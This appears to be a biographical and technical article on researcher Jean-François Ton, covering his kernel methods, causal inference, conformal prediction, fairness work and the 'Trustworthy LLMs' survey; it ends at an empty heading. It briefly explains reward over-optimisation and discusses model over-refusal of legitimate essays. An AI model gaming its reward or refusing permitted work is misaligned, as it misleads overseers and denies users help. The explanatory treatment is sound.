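# Jean-François Ton: from statistical machine learning at Oxford to language model alignment at ByteDance

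## Education, career dates and the statistical ideas he started from

Jean-François Ton is a machine learning researcher at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company behind TikTok. He works in London for Seed, its AI research unit, where he studies large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Much of what he has published since 2023 deals with alignment, or making such models behave as people intend. He trained as a statistician and came to alignment through a company team for responsible AI, which covers research on fairness, safety and reliability in deployed systems. In his papers on language models, he returns to questions that statisticians ask of any estimate, including how much data it needs and how far anyone should trust it.

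### Career

According to his CV, Ton studied mathematics at Imperial College London from 2013 to 2016. He then moved to Oxford for a master's in applied statistics (October 2016 to August 2017) and a doctorate (DPhil) in statistics and machine learning (September 2017 to September 2022). Yee Whye Teh and Dino Sejdinovic supervised the doctorate.

Ton did two research internships during those years. From July 2020 to February 2021 he was at Apple under Joshua Susskind, where he worked on language models that look up stored text as they predict. From October 2021 to February 2022 he was at Amazon in Tübingen under Dominik Janzing, where he worked on causal methods for time series.

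He joined ByteDance in April 2022, five months before the end date he gives for his doctorate. The real overlap was probably shorter, because he seems to have finished writing his thesis at about the time he changed jobs. He dated the thesis, *Causal Reasoning and Meta Learning using Kernel Mean Embeddings* (2022), to Hilary term, which runs from January to March at Oxford.

Ton's job title on his CV is Senior Research Scientist in Responsible AI for LLMs. On his website he leaves out "Responsible AI" and describes his subject as "how LLMs can learn, adapt, and cooperate". He lists the ByteDance job as current, and there is no sign that he changed posts in 2026. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reported in October that Seed, his unit, had created an Alignment & Preparedness team and wanted to recruit ten researchers. Ton does not list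 himself as a member of that team, and describes his own work as reward modelling and systems of several cooperating models.

### Reward models and RLHF

A reward model scores a language model's new answers in place of a human judge. It learns to do this from pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. Developers then tune the language model to give answers that score highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

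The reward model is only an estimate, made from a limited number of comparisons. If developers tune a language model hard enough against it, the score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers stalls or falls. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation. One natural response is to use uncertainty quantification, which measures how reliable each prediction is, and to trust the doubtful scores less.

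In the second year of his doctorate, Ton listed his research interests as kernel methods in meta-learning, Gaussian processes and learning without labels.

### Kernels and kernel mean embeddings

A kernel is a function that takes two data points and returns a number for how similar they are. The number has to equal an inner product between two lists of features, one list for each point:

k(x, y) = ⟨φ(x), φ(y)⟩

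The kernel k(x, y) = (1 + xy)² multiplies out to 1 + 2xy + x²y², which is the inner product of (1, √2·x, x²) and (1, √2·y, y²). Computing (1 + xy)² therefore compares three features of x and y without writing the features down. This saves little work with three features, but the Gaussian kernel, exp(−(x − y)²/2), corresponds to an infinitely long list of them, and its formula is just as short. A method that can only fit straight lines can fit complicated curves when it works on such features, and the kernel makes it unnecessary to compute them.

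A kernel mean embedding does the same for a whole probability distribution P. It is the average of the features over everything P can produce:

μ(P) = E[φ(X)], where X follows P

For example, if P is a coin toss between −1 and +1 and Q is always 0, both have mean 0, so their means don't distinguish them. The kernel k(x, y) = (1 + xy)² maps P to the point (1, 0, 1) and Q to (1, 0, 0), which are a distance of 1 apart. The squared distance can also be calculated from kernel values alone, without computing the features. It is the average of k over pairs from P (2), plus the average over pairs from Q (1), minus twice the average over mixed pairs (2 × 1), which equals 1.

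Whether two distributions map to the same point depends on the kernel. Let R give −2 or +2 with probability 1/8 each and 0 otherwise. R has the same mean and variance as P, so the kernel (1 + xy)² maps both to the same point. The Gaussian kernel separates them by a squared distance of about 0.15, and it maps any two different distributions to different points. In the abstract of *Causal reasoning and meta learning using kernel mean embeddings*, Ton gives this kind of case as his motive, because real data often have several peaks and he wanted to represent them without many assumptions about their shape.

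Once a dataset is represented as a point, another learning method can take it as input. This is useful in meta-learning, which means training on many related tasks so that a new task needs only a few examples. Each task is a small dataset that the method has to summarise. It is also useful in causal inference, which means working out from data what would happen if someone changed something, and not only what tends to occur together. *The Randomized Causation Coefficient* (2014), an early example of the causal use, turns each dataset into a feature vector using its mean embedding and tries to infer the causal relationship from that vector. The paper acknowledges that no method can do this in full generality. Ton's thesis combines the meta-learning and causal uses.

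### Why exact kernel methods are slow, and the random shortcut

Kernel methods compare every data point with every other. Kernel ridge regression, one of the most common, stores all n² comparisons in a table K and finds its weights α by solving

(K + nλI)α = y

where y holds the observed values, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the penalty on complicated functions. Solving this takes on the order of n³ steps. With 100,000 observations the table alone has ten billion entries, about 80 gigabytes at ordinary precision, and twice the data means eight times the work.

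Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht proposed a way round this in 2007, random Fourier features. It applies to kernels that depend only on the difference x − y, as the Gaussian one does. By a theorem of Salomon Bochner, any such kernel (scaled so that k(x, x) = 1) is an average of waves, with frequencies ω that follow some probability distribution:

k(x, y) = E[cos(ω(x − y))] = E[cos(ωx)cos(ωy) + sin(ωx)sin(ωy)]

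The right-hand side splits into a part for x and a part for y, so we can draw s frequencies at random and replace each data point with its s cosines and s sines. The average over the draws approximates the kernel. The problem then becomes ordinary linear regression on these cosines and sines, which takes about ns² + s³ steps and requires storing about ns numbers. For the Gaussian kernel above, the frequencies come from a standard normal distribution.

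Ton's first paper, *Spatial Mapping with Gaussian Processes and Nonstationary Fourier Features* (Ton, Flaxman and colleagues, 2017), built on this trick. It used Gaussian processes, a probabilistic relative of kernel ridge regression that gives every prediction an error bar. The paper is very likely his master's thesis, since his CV mentions a journal version of the thesis and lists no other paper from those years. The journal *Spatial Statistics* published it in 2018.

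A kernel that depends only on x − y gives two places 50 kilometres apart the same similarity on a coast as on a plateau. To avoid this, they drew frequencies in pairs and combined the waves of both at each point, so that the kernel could depend on where the points lie as well as on the gap between them. They also learned the frequencies from the data instead of fixing them in advance, and multiplied them by random noise during training to curb overfitting.

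On 3,295 days of Google's share price, the new method had a mean squared error of 3.29 × 10⁻⁵, against 5.69 × 10⁻⁵ for standard random features. The standard version also kept its frequencies fixed, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of location-dependent kernels. Ton and his co-authors then predicted land temperature anomalies at roughly 83,000 map points in East Africa from 4,000 others, using only latitude and longitude. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values. For this dataset, they compared the two kinds of kernel using pictures of their covariances and gave no error for the simpler one.

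### How many random features are enough

The shortcut is only useful if s is much smaller than n. For years, people got good results with few features, but the proofs that measured how well random features reproduce the table K required about as many features as data points, which would save nothing.

Li, Ton and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Unified Analysis of Random Fourier Features*, asked instead how many features are needed to keep the final predictions as good as those of the exact method. Zhu Li was the first of four authors and Ton the second. The paper appeared in 2019 at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, and an extended version followed in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2021. OxCSML (2019), the computational statistics and machine learning group at Oxford, reported that the ICML paper was one of seven, out of 3,424 submissions, to receive an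 honorable mention in the best paper awards.

Their answer turns on a quantity d, the number of effective degrees of freedom. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of K (its strengths in different directions), then

d = Σ σᵢ / (σᵢ + nλ)

A direction much stronger than the penalty nλ adds nearly 1 to the sum, and a much weaker one adds nearly 0. So d is roughly the number of directions the data can support, and it is often far below n.

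It also matters how the frequencies are drawn. Plain sampling takes them from the kernel's own distribution p and ignores the data. The alternative is to sample by ridge leverage scores. For a frequency v, let z be the list of values its feature takes at the n data points; its score is

p(v) · zᵀ(K + nλI)⁻¹z

Relative to p(v), the score is high when the feature varies across the data in a direction that K represents weakly, and low when many other features carry similar information. Sampling in proportion to the scores therefore draws fewer near-duplicates. Reweighting each feature keeps the average equal to the original kernel.

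For kernel ridge regression, Li and colleagues proved that the following numbers of features suffice:

- plain sampling: s ≥ 5(z₀²/λ) · log(16d/δ)
- leverage sampling: s ≥ 5d · log(16d/δ)

Here z₀ is the largest value a feature can take and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected error then exceeds the exact method's by at most 2λ plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n. If λ itself shrinks like 1/√n, the approximate method learns at the same worst-case rate as the exact one.

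Some invented but plausible values give a feel for the sizes. Let n be 100,000, λ = 1/√n, z₀ = 1, d = 50 and δ = 0.05. Plain sampling then needs about 15,300 features and leverage sampling about 2,400. How the gap grows with n depends on how quickly the eigenvalues fall away (constants left out):

| Eigenvalues of K | Plain sampling | Leverage sampling |
|---|---|---|
| fall exponentially | √n · log log n | log n · log log n |
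| fall like 1/i²ᵗ, with t at least 1 | √n · log n | n^(1/(4t)) · log n |
| fall like 1/i | √n · log n | √n · log n |

For plain sampling, the new bound is a modest advance. It improves on the best earlier result, √n · log n, only in the exponential case, where it replaces log n with log log n. Most of the saving is in the right-hand column, and even that disappears when the eigenvalues fall slowly.

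The analysis is called "unified" in the title because the same argument also covers support vector machines and logistic regression, both used for sorting data into classes. Their loss functions give a weaker bound, and plain sampling needs about n · log n features, more than there are data points. Li and colleagues reduced this to about √n only by assuming that the best classifier can be represented with the sampled features, an assumption they called somewhat limiting.

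Leverage sampling is also circular, since computing the scores exactly means inverting the matrix that everyone wants to avoid inverting. They therefore draw a pool of s features by plain sampling, compute approximate scores from an s × s matrix, and use those scores to redraw a much smaller set from the pool. Training still requires as much initial computation as plain random features. The method reduces computation later, in repeated fitting and especially in prediction, where each new point needs only the small set.

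They tested the two-stage method with a Gaussian kernel on two regression and two classification datasets, all public, and ran each experiment ten times. They compared it only with plain sampling. With the same number of features, leverage sampling had clearly lower error on both regression tasks, where the confidence intervals did not overlap, and usually had lower error on classification. They left for later a comparison with other data-dependent ways of choosing features and with the Nyström method, the main alternative shortcut, which approximates K from a subset of the data points.

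## Doctoral research at Oxford, 2018 to 2022: meta-learning, causality and uncertainty

On an early CV, Ton titled his thesis "Meta-Learning using Kernel Methods". The CV probably dates from the winter of 2020–21, since it lists his Apple internship as current and includes papers accepted for 2021 conferences. It gives his interests as Gaussian processes, meta-learning, deep learning and Bayesian quadrature, a way of estimating integrals with error bars. He did not list causality as an interest, although the CV already included one causal paper. The title of the finished thesis puts "Causal Reasoning" before "Meta Learning".

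Ton first used embeddings to summarise small datasets for meta-learning. He then used the same kind of summary to tell causes from effects, and later to estimate what an intervention would do.

### Learning a whole distribution from a few points

Most regression methods predict an average, which can be misleading. On a circle of radius 1 centred at the origin, each x strictly between −1 and 1 has two possible values of y, √(1 − x²) and −√(1 − x²). Their average is 0, but the point (x, 0) is not on the circle. In *Noise Contrastive Meta-Learning for Conditional Density Estimation using Kernel Mean Embeddings* (2019), Ton, Chan and colleagues tried to learn the full conditional density p(y|x), which describes how likely each y is for a given x, from as few as 15 points. The paper appeared in 2021 at AISTATS, a conference on machine learning and statistics.

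Because so few points rarely determine a density by themselves, the method relies on meta-learning. It splits each training dataset into context points, which it uses to build a summary, and target points, which it uses to test the summary. For a new dataset, the method needs only context points and no further training.

The summary is a conditional mean embedding, the average of the features of y among cases with a given x. Two neural networks turn x and y into features. For a new x, the method estimates the embedding from the context points (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ):

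μ(x) = Σ βᵢ(x) φ(yᵢ), with β(x) = (K + λI)⁻¹k(x)

This is kernel ridge regression with the features of y in place of y, where k(x) contains the similarity of the new x to each context x.

An embedding is only a point in feature space, and turning it into a density takes more work. The method gives each candidate y a score, s(x, y) = ⟨μ(x), φ(y)⟩, which is high when y resembles the values that occur near x. It then models the density as

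p(y|x) = exp(s(x, y) + b(x))

where b(x) should make the total probability equal 1. Computing b(x) exactly would require an integral for every x, so another network estimates it.

To train all these networks, Ton and his co-authors used noise contrastive estimation, which replaces the problem of estimating a density with the problem of telling real data from fake. For each real y they drew ten fakes from a distribution q with a known formula. The probability that a given y is real is then

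P = p(y|x) / (p(y|x) + 10·q(y))

and rearranging gives p(y|x) = 10·q(y)·P/(1 − P). So a classifier that gets P right also provides the density. If it gives some y an even chance of being real, the density there is ten times q(y). If it gives 1 chance in 11, p equals q.

The fake y values came from a smoothed distribution of all the y's in the same dataset, which kept them plausible. If they had been far from the real values, the classifier could have rejected them without using x, and the networks would have learned nothing about how y depends on x.

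The table shows average log-likelihoods on new datasets, where higher is better. MetaCDE is the new method, and the Neural Process is an earlier meta-learning method that is poor at modelling densities with several peaks.

| Test | Context points | MetaCDE | Best rival | Neural Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial curves with several y per x | 50 | 197.8 | 163.0 | −81.1 |
| Pairs of angles in molecules | 20 | −305.5 | −317.9 | −426.8 |
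| New York taxi drop-offs, given the tip | 200 | −1,685.5 | −1,695.9 | −3,050.2 |

MetaCDE clearly beat its best rival on the artificial curves, but only narrowly on the taxi data. Its best rival on the molecules was the group's own variant, which replaced the embedding with an ordinary neural summary. This variant did much better than MetaCDE on the artificial curves when given only 15 context points (114.4 against 51.7). Ton and colleagues suspected that it had memorised the training tasks, and it did fail when they made the tasks more varied. They also expected MetaCDE to scale badly when y has many dimensions, and tested it only with one or two.

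Ton was also second author of *MetaFun* (2020), a meta-learning method that summarises a dataset as a function and improves the function step by step. Its abstract, on a University of Oxford page, reports record results on two tests of classifying images from few examples.

### Which of two variables is the cause?

High places tend to be cold. We know that altitude affects temperature and not the other way round, but we can't tell this from a table of altitudes and temperatures alone. Any joint distribution factors both ways, as p(x)p(y|x) and as p(y)p(x|y), so both directions can describe the data perfectly. We could determine the causal direction with an experiment, but experiments are often impossible.

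Ton, Sejdinovic and Fukumizu (2020), in *Meta Learning for Causal Direction*, therefore needed an extra assumption. They supposed that a mechanism f generates the effect Y from the cause X and independent noise Z, Y = f(X, Z), and that this mechanism tends to be simpler than the one in the reverse direction. A model of limited size should then fit better from cause to effect. The size limit is essential because a network that is too large fits both directions well, and the difference disappears.

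Their starting point was an existing method, Causal Generative Neural Networks (CGNN), which trains separate networks from scratch for each direction of each dataset. This is slow and needs plenty of data. Ton and his co-authors trained one network on many datasets whose causal direction they knew. Their method, meta-CGNN, works as follows:

1. It summarises the dataset, either with conditional mean embeddings or with a neural network that averages over the points.
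2. The summary shifts and rescales the layers of the main network, which adapts it to this dataset without retraining.
3. The network takes the x's and random noise and generates artificial y's.
4. The method measures how far the generated pairs are from the real ones, using the distance between their kernel mean embeddings.
5. It repeats this with x and y swapped, and picks the direction with the smaller distance.

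They tested it on three artificial collections of 300 cause-effect pairs, each split into 100 for training and 200 for testing. The version with the neural summary chose the right direction in 70% to 80% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was nearly the same whether a dataset had 1,500 points or 100. Without the layers that shift and rescale the network, accuracy ranged from 46% to 73%.

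They also tested on 99 real pairs from the Tübingen benchmark, a standard collection for this problem, and their charts show meta-CGNN among the best methods there. Training CGNN on all the datasets together, with no summary, gave only 55% to 60%. Meta-CGNN needed less than a minute for each new dataset, compared with 24 minutes for CGNN.

Meta-CGNN performed more consistently than its rivals, but it was not always the best. The Randomized Causation Coefficient, the earlier embedding method, scored 92% on the collection with mixed kinds of noise, where meta-CGNN scored 75%, but only 50% on another artificial collection and 39% on the Tübingen pairs. The earlier method normally trains on thousands of artificial datasets and here had only about a hundred. Meta-CGNN also had an advantage on the artificial tests over methods that treat each dataset separately, because it had trained on pairs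 from the same generator as the test pairs. A user with a new scientific problem may have no similar pairs to train on.

The assumption can also fail outright. If Y is a linear function of X plus Gaussian noise, and X is also Gaussian, the reverse relationship has the same form, so neither direction is simpler. Hidden common causes are probably a bigger problem in practice. Children with larger feet know more words because both depend on age, but the method can only output that foot size causes vocabulary or the reverse. The assumption that the noise is independent of X excludes such cases, but data on X and Y alone may not show whether there is a hidden common cause.

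### Combining two studies of one causal chain

Sometimes the causal direction is known, but nobody has measured the whole chain. In *BayesIMP*, Siu Lun Chau, Ton and colleagues (2021) took the example of a doctor who wants to know how a dose of statin, a cholesterol drug, affects the volume of a prostate tumour. One study recorded statin doses and levels of PSA, a protein in the blood, and another recorded PSA and tumour volume, but no patient had both dose and volume recorded. Chau and Ton contributed equally to the paper, which appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

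The quantity they wanted is E[T | do(X = x)], the average tumour volume T if doctors set the dose X to x. The "do" matters because patients who happen to take high doses may differ in other ways, for example in age. If the study recorded those differences Z, and they account for all the confounding, a standard correction averages over them:

p(y | do(x)) = ∫ p(y | x, z) p(z) dz

Here Y is the PSA level. The method then assumes that the dose affects the tumour only through PSA, so the answer is an inner product of two pieces:

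E[T | do(X = x)] = ⟨f, μ(x)⟩

The embedding μ(x) represents the distribution of PSA under dose x and comes from the statin study. The function f predicts tumour volume from PSA and comes from the tumour study. Because μ(x) represents the whole distribution, the approach still works when that distribution has two peaks.

Both pieces are estimates, and BayesIMP gives each a Gaussian process so that it carries its own uncertainty. A simplified case with invented numbers shows how the two combine. Suppose that volume is proportional to PSA, so that only the mean of PSA matters:

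- From the statin study, mean PSA at this dose is m = 4, with a standard deviation of 0.5.
- From the tumour study, each unit of PSA goes with a = 1.5 cm³ of tumour, with a standard deviation of 0.3.

The estimated volume is 1.5 × 4 = 6 cm³. If the two errors are independent, its variance is

m²·Var(a) + a²·Var(m) + Var(a)·Var(m) = 1.44 + 0.5625 + 0.0225 = 2.025

which gives a standard deviation of about 1.4 cm³. Now suppose that few patients took this dose, so that the standard deviation of m is 2. The variance rises to 1.44 + 9 + 0.36 = 10.8, and the standard deviation to 3.3. An analyst who counted only the uncertainty in the tumour study would report 1.2 in both cases.

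Chau and colleagues found the same pattern in a test with 100 artificial points in each dataset. A version that counted only the second dataset's uncertainty was overconfident where the first dataset was sparse, and one that counted only the first's was overconfident where the mediating variable took values missing from the second. BayesIMP widened its intervals in both places, and its stated probabilities came closest to the true ones.

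They then used these uncertainties to decide which dose to try next when searching for the best one. BayesIMP found the best dose in fewer trials than Causal Bayesian Optimisation, an existing method, and its lead was larger when the mediating variable's distribution had two peaks. But simpler versions that each included only one source of uncertainty sometimes did as well or better.

The statin experiment used simulated patients, so it provides no evidence about the drug. It also does not quite fit the central assumption, because PSA is mainly a marker that tumours raise, and in the first study's simulator the dose affects cancer directly and cancer then affects PSA. BayesIMP needs the user to supply the correct causal graph, and its error bars do not account for the chance that the graph is wrong.

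### Intervals for a decision rule that was never tried

A website's operators may want to use records of past page recommendations and user responses to predict how a new rule for choosing pages would perform before they adopt it. Statisticians call this problem off-policy evaluation and its setting a contextual bandit, in which someone sees a context x (the user), takes an action a (the page) and observes an outcome y. Most methods estimate the average outcome under the new rule, which can hide a substantial risk of bad outcomes.

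*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (Taufiq, Ton and colleagues, 2022) gives an interval for the individual outcome instead. Muhammad Faaiz Taufiq and Ton were joint first authors and tossed a coin to decide the order of their names. The paper came out in June 2022, with ByteDance as Ton's affiliation, and appeared at NeurIPS that year.

The method builds on conformal prediction, which adds reliable intervals to almost any predictive model. The user holds back some cases and scores how badly the model predicts each. For a 90% interval, the user finds the score that about 90% of these cases fall below, then includes every outcome that would give the new case a lower score. This works because the new case's score is equally likely to fall at any rank among the held-back scores.

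A new decision rule breaks that symmetry, because it changes how often each outcome occurs. The solution is to weight each held-back case by how much more likely its outcome is under the new rule:

w(x, y) = p_new(y|x) / p_old(y|x)

Suppose a hospital gives drug A to 80% of similar patients and drug B to 20%, and wants to reverse the shares. If half recover on A and 90% on B, the change would raise the recovery rate from 58% to 82% and lower the non-recovery rate from 42% to 18%. The method therefore weights each recorded recovery by 0.82/0.58 = 1.41 and each non-recovery by 0.18/0.42 = 0.43, then takes the weighted 90th percentile of the scores. It repeats this calculation for each candidate outcome, because the candidate's own weight also affects the percentile.

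If the weights are exact, the interval contains the true outcome with probability at least 90%, for any number of held-back cases and any distribution of outcomes. In practice the weights are estimates, and the guarantee weakens to

P(outcome in interval) ≥ 0.9 − ½·E|ŵ − w|

with the average taken over the old data. If the estimated weights are off by 0.1 on average, the guarantee falls from 90% to 85%. Nobody knows the size of this error in a real application, so the practical guarantee is softer than the theorem for exact weights suggests.

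The 90% is also an average over all users, so coverage could be 95% for four fifths of them and 70% for the rest. Running the method separately within each group fixes this for groups chosen in advance. The probability also averages over the possible sets of held-back cases, so an unlucky set can give intervals that cover too little. Wan, Li and Wu (2025), in *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits*, developed a version that aims for the required coverage on the dataset at hand, with high probability.

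All of this requires that the old rule sometimes produced every outcome the new one can produce, and that the records include everything that influenced both the action and the outcome. If doctors gave drug B only to patients who looked strong, and nobody wrote that down, the intervals would be wrong and nothing in the data would show it. *Conformal Off-policy Prediction* (2022), a separate paper from the same month with nearly the same title, makes similar assumptions and requires the old rule to give every action a minimum probability in every context.

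Taufiq and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with a target of 90%:

| Method | Coverage, same rule | Coverage, largest change of rule | Width, largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 90% | 91% | 10.0 |
| Conformal prediction without weights | 90% | 85% | 9.0 |
| Intervals taken directly from the outcome model | 90% | 87% | 8.3 |
| Reweighted outcomes, ignoring the context | 89% | 94% | 43.1 |

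The comparison with the outcome model is the most informative, because the new method uses the same model to estimate its weights. The new method seems less affected by the model's errors. On a Microsoft dataset of web pages and relevance ratings, with simulated decision rules, the new method's coverage stayed between 89% and 91%. Leaving out the weights did less harm there, as coverage rose from 91% to 96% and the only drawback was that the prediction sets were larger than necessary.

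### Language models at Apple

*Regularized Training of Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (Ton, Talbott and colleagues, 2021) reported work from Ton's Apple internship on a model called kNN-LM. Before predicting a word, kNN-LM searches its training text for the passages whose internal representations are closest to that of the current passage. It then combines a prediction based on the words that followed those passages with the language model's own prediction. In the paper's experiments, giving the stored passages 30% of the weight worked best.

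Its designers had added the search after training. Ton and his co-authors trained the model with the search in mind, and first tried pulling together the representations of passages that lead to the same word. They found that simply penalizing the squared length of each representation worked about as well. On WIKI-103, a set of Wikipedia articles with 103 million tokens, the penalty lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 16.09 to 15.89. On the much smaller WIKI-2, perplexity fell from 74.11 to 70.63. The gain seemed to come mostly from common words, and too strong a penalty made the results worse.

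Ton lists the paper on his later CV under NAACL 2021, a conference on language processing. That conference took place in June 2021, but the public version of the paper dates from September and names no venue, so the year on the CV may be a mistake for 2022.

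## Joining ByteDance Research and the 2023 survey of trustworthy language models

By January 2023 the responsible AI team at ByteDance was among the research teams Hang Li led. He had just become Head of Research when he listed his teams in an interview with ACM (2023), a society for computing professionals. The others included natural language processing, robotics and AI for science. ByteDance does not seem to have announced when it set up the responsible AI team, so it is unclear whether Ton, who arrived in 2022, was an early member. *Hang Li's homepage* still describes him as leading the responsible AI work, but Tsinghua AIR, a research institute where he is chief scientist, describes his ByteDance posts in the past tense.

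Yang Liu is the last author of three of the four fairness papers on Ton's CV. IEEE.tv describes him as an assistant professor at UC Santa Cruz since 2019 with an interest in algorithmic fairness. He gave ByteDance Research as his affiliation on one 2024 paper with Ton and Santa Cruz on another. The author lists suggest that he directed much of the team's research, but neither he nor ByteDance seems to have published a title or dates for that role.

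### What fairness costs on a given dataset

One common definition of fairness, demographic parity, asks a model to select the same share of every group. For two groups, the violation is

|P(selected | group 1) − P(selected | group 0)|

Reducing this number often makes a model less accurate. In *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024) argued that how much accuracy is lost depends on the dataset, and gave the example of crime records from two communities. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each community has two groups of equal size. In the first community, 20% of each group has a conviction, so a perfect model flags 20% of each and has no violation. In the second, the shares are 40% and 10%, so a perfect model has a violation of 0.3. Reducing that to 0.1 means misclassifying at least 10% of people, and removing it means misclassifying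 at least 15%. A rule that every model must stay below 0.1 would therefore not lower a perfect model's accuracy in the first community, but would lower it by at least ten percentage points in the second.

Taufiq, Ton and Liu wanted the whole curve, which gives the smallest violation that any model of a certain type can reach at each level of accuracy. The usual way to trace it is to train many models, each of which minimises

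prediction error + λ × fairness penalty

for a different λ. They trained a single network that takes λ as an extra input and saw many random values of it during training. Afterwards the user can vary λ without retraining. The value of λ shifts and rescales the network's layers, much as the dataset summary did in meta-CGNN.

The curve is still only an estimate from limited data, so they added confidence intervals using cases held back from training. With n such cases, the measured accuracy is unlikely to exceed the true accuracy by more than

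√(log(2/α) / 2n)

For n = 2,000 and α = 0.05, this is 0.03. If the network scores 85% at some λ, its true accuracy is at least 82%, with a 2.5% risk of error. Suppose a similar calculation puts its violation at no more than 0.12, with the same risk. Then, with 95% probability, the network reaches at least 82% accuracy with a violation of 0.12 or less. The best possible model does at least as well, so the upper limit holds even if the network was badly trained.

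The lower limit is weaker because the network may be less fair than it could be, by an unknown amount. Taufiq, Ton and Liu trained a couple of ordinary models separately and, if any of them beat the network, lowered the limit by the largest gap. This is a sensible check, but it can't rule out the existence of a much better model that they didn't train.

In their experiments, near-perfect fairness was much easier to reach on Jigsaw, a text dataset, than on COMPAS, a table of criminal justice records. They also used the intervals to audit existing methods. About 45% of the results from adversarial training, a well-known approach, were above the upper limit, so a fairer model with the same accuracy very probably existed. The figure for the best rival method was 3%. Their single network took 105 minutes to train, while the rivals mostly needed about 40 models at roughly 100 minutes each.

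They called the range inside the intervals "permissible", which is a strong word because the intervals show what a type of model can achieve on the existing data. If past discrimination produced the gap between the groups, the curve will make a large violation look unavoidable, and someone still has to decide whether to use the model at all.

*Fair Classifiers that Abstain without Harm* (Yin, Ton and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that lets an existing classifier pass some cases to a human. The method chooses these cases so that the remaining decisions meet a fairness target without lowering any group's accuracy.

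### The survey and its seven categories

In *Trustworthy LLMs* (2023), Liu, Yao, Ton and colleagues turned from classifiers to language models. OpenAI had spent six months aligning GPT-4 before releasing it, but other developers had little guidance on how to check whether a model's answers fitted social norms, values and regulations. The survey was meant to provide that guidance. Yang Liu and Yuanshun Yao co-led it. Ton is the third of nine authors and Hang Li the last, and there is no public record of which parts Ton wrote. The first version came out in August 2023 and a revision in March 2024. Ton's CV lists the survey as a preprint.

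The survey divides trustworthiness into seven categories and 29 sub-categories:

| Category | Sub-categories |
|---|---|
| Reliability | misinformation, hallucination, inconsistency, miscalibration, sycophancy |
| Safety | violence, unlawful conduct, harms to minors, adult content, mental health issues, privacy violation |
| Fairness | injustice, stereotype bias, preference bias, disparate performance |
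| Resistance to misuse | propaganda, cyberattacks, social engineering, leaking copyrighted content |
| Explainability and reasoning | lack of interpretability, limited logical reasoning, limited causal reasoning |
| Social norms | toxicity, unawareness of emotions, cultural insensitivity |
| Robustness | prompt attacks, paradigm and distribution shifts, interventional effect, poisoning attacks |

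Liu and colleagues chose the categories by reading the existing literature and considering how many uses of language models would suffer, and how badly, if a model failed in each. They did not claim to cover everything. Alignment with people's intentions can conflict with the fourth category, where a trustworthy model has to refuse what its user intends, and this conflict came up again in their results.

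### Letting models write and grade the tests

They tested eight sub-categories on six models. They used developers' public statements to rank the models from unaligned to heavily aligned: davinci (an early OpenAI model), OPT-1.3B, text-davinci-003, flan-t5-xxl, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Human labelling could not keep up with new releases, so they used models to write many of the questions and GPT-4 to grade many of the answers, and had people audit the results.

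For the safety test, the researchers used text-davinci-003 to extract keywords from a public set of conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful answers. Many keywords did not fit their topic, so the researchers cleaned the list by hand. They then had the same model write an unethical, dangerous, illegal or hostile question about each keyword. They chose text-davinci-003 because it wrote offensive questions more readily than ChatGPT and, unlike davinci, could follow the instruction.

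This produced 984 prompts, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 passed on nearly all of them. Liu and colleagues described the score as the share of unsafe questions that a model refused. But they asked GPT-4 whether each answer contained anything harmful, so a model could also pass without refusing, for example by advising a user who asked about revenge to let it go.

The fairness test used 361 multiple-choice questions based on stereotypes about women, such as who is more emotional in relationships. The options were usually "Women", "Men" and "Refuse to answer", and only refusal counted as correct. Refusal rates ranged from about 30% to 60%, and even GPT-4 stayed below 60%. According to the survey's text, more aligned models refuse more often, but the chart's caption contradicts this, describing all three models as performing poorly, "especially the most well-aligned gpt-4". The chart shows six models,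 so the caption may be left over from an earlier version.

They used the same questions to compare a model's stated confidence with its internal confidence, the probability it assigns to each option when it generates an answer. The earth mover's distance is based on how much probability would have to move to make the two agree. If a model states 25%, 25% and 50% for the three options, but its internal probabilities are 5%, 5% and 90%, 40 percentage points would have to move. OpenAI did not reveal the internal probabilities of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the researchers asked each question 20 times and counted the answers. With so few repeats, an estimate of 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

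The match was closest for text-davinci-003 and similar for ChatGPT and GPT-4. The other three models could not express their confidence properly. However, a close match does not mean that the answer is good. In one of the survey's examples, text-davinci-003 chose the stereotype and put its confidence at 100%. Liu and colleagues noted this confident unfairness and warned that the result might not carry over to other questions.

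### When nonsense counts as a refusal

To test for misuse, the researchers asked each model to invent bad stories about celebrities, recruit for terrorism, argue for extreme political opinions and write code for cyberattacks. GPT-4 judged whether each model had refused. On three of the four tasks, ChatGPT and GPT-4 did best, but davinci and OPT-1.3B refused more often than the better-aligned text-davinci-003 and flan-t5-xxl. When the researchers read the answers, they found that davinci was producing nonsense, which GPT-4 had labelled as refusal.

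The ranking was almost reversed for political propaganda, which the more aligned models were more likely to write on request. Liu and colleagues concluded that training a model to follow instructions can do more harm than good unless it is also trained to be trustworthy. The warning is fair, but one of their examples of extreme propaganda was an argument for ending all welfare programmes. Many people would expect a good assistant to write that essay and would consider a refusal a failure.

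Three other tests gave a mixed picture:

- **Hallucination:** Models chose between a correct and an invented answer to 300 questions. GPT-4 did best and the unaligned models did worst, but an irrelevant reply also counted as a hallucination. Elsewhere the survey has a more vivid example: text-davinci-003 gave 2019 as the year in which "Jean-Francois Bryant Curry", an invented player with Ton's first name, joined the NBA.
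- **Copyright:** The researchers prompted the models with 1,000 passages from the first Harry Potter book. Nearly 20% of davinci's continuations and 18% of GPT-4's were almost identical to the original, so alignment made little difference.
- **Typos:** ChatGPT and GPT-4 were surprisingly easy to throw off. They had to say whether a sentence made sense, and often changed their answer to "No" once it was full of spelling mistakes. That isn't an unreasonable reply.

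### The causal reasoning test

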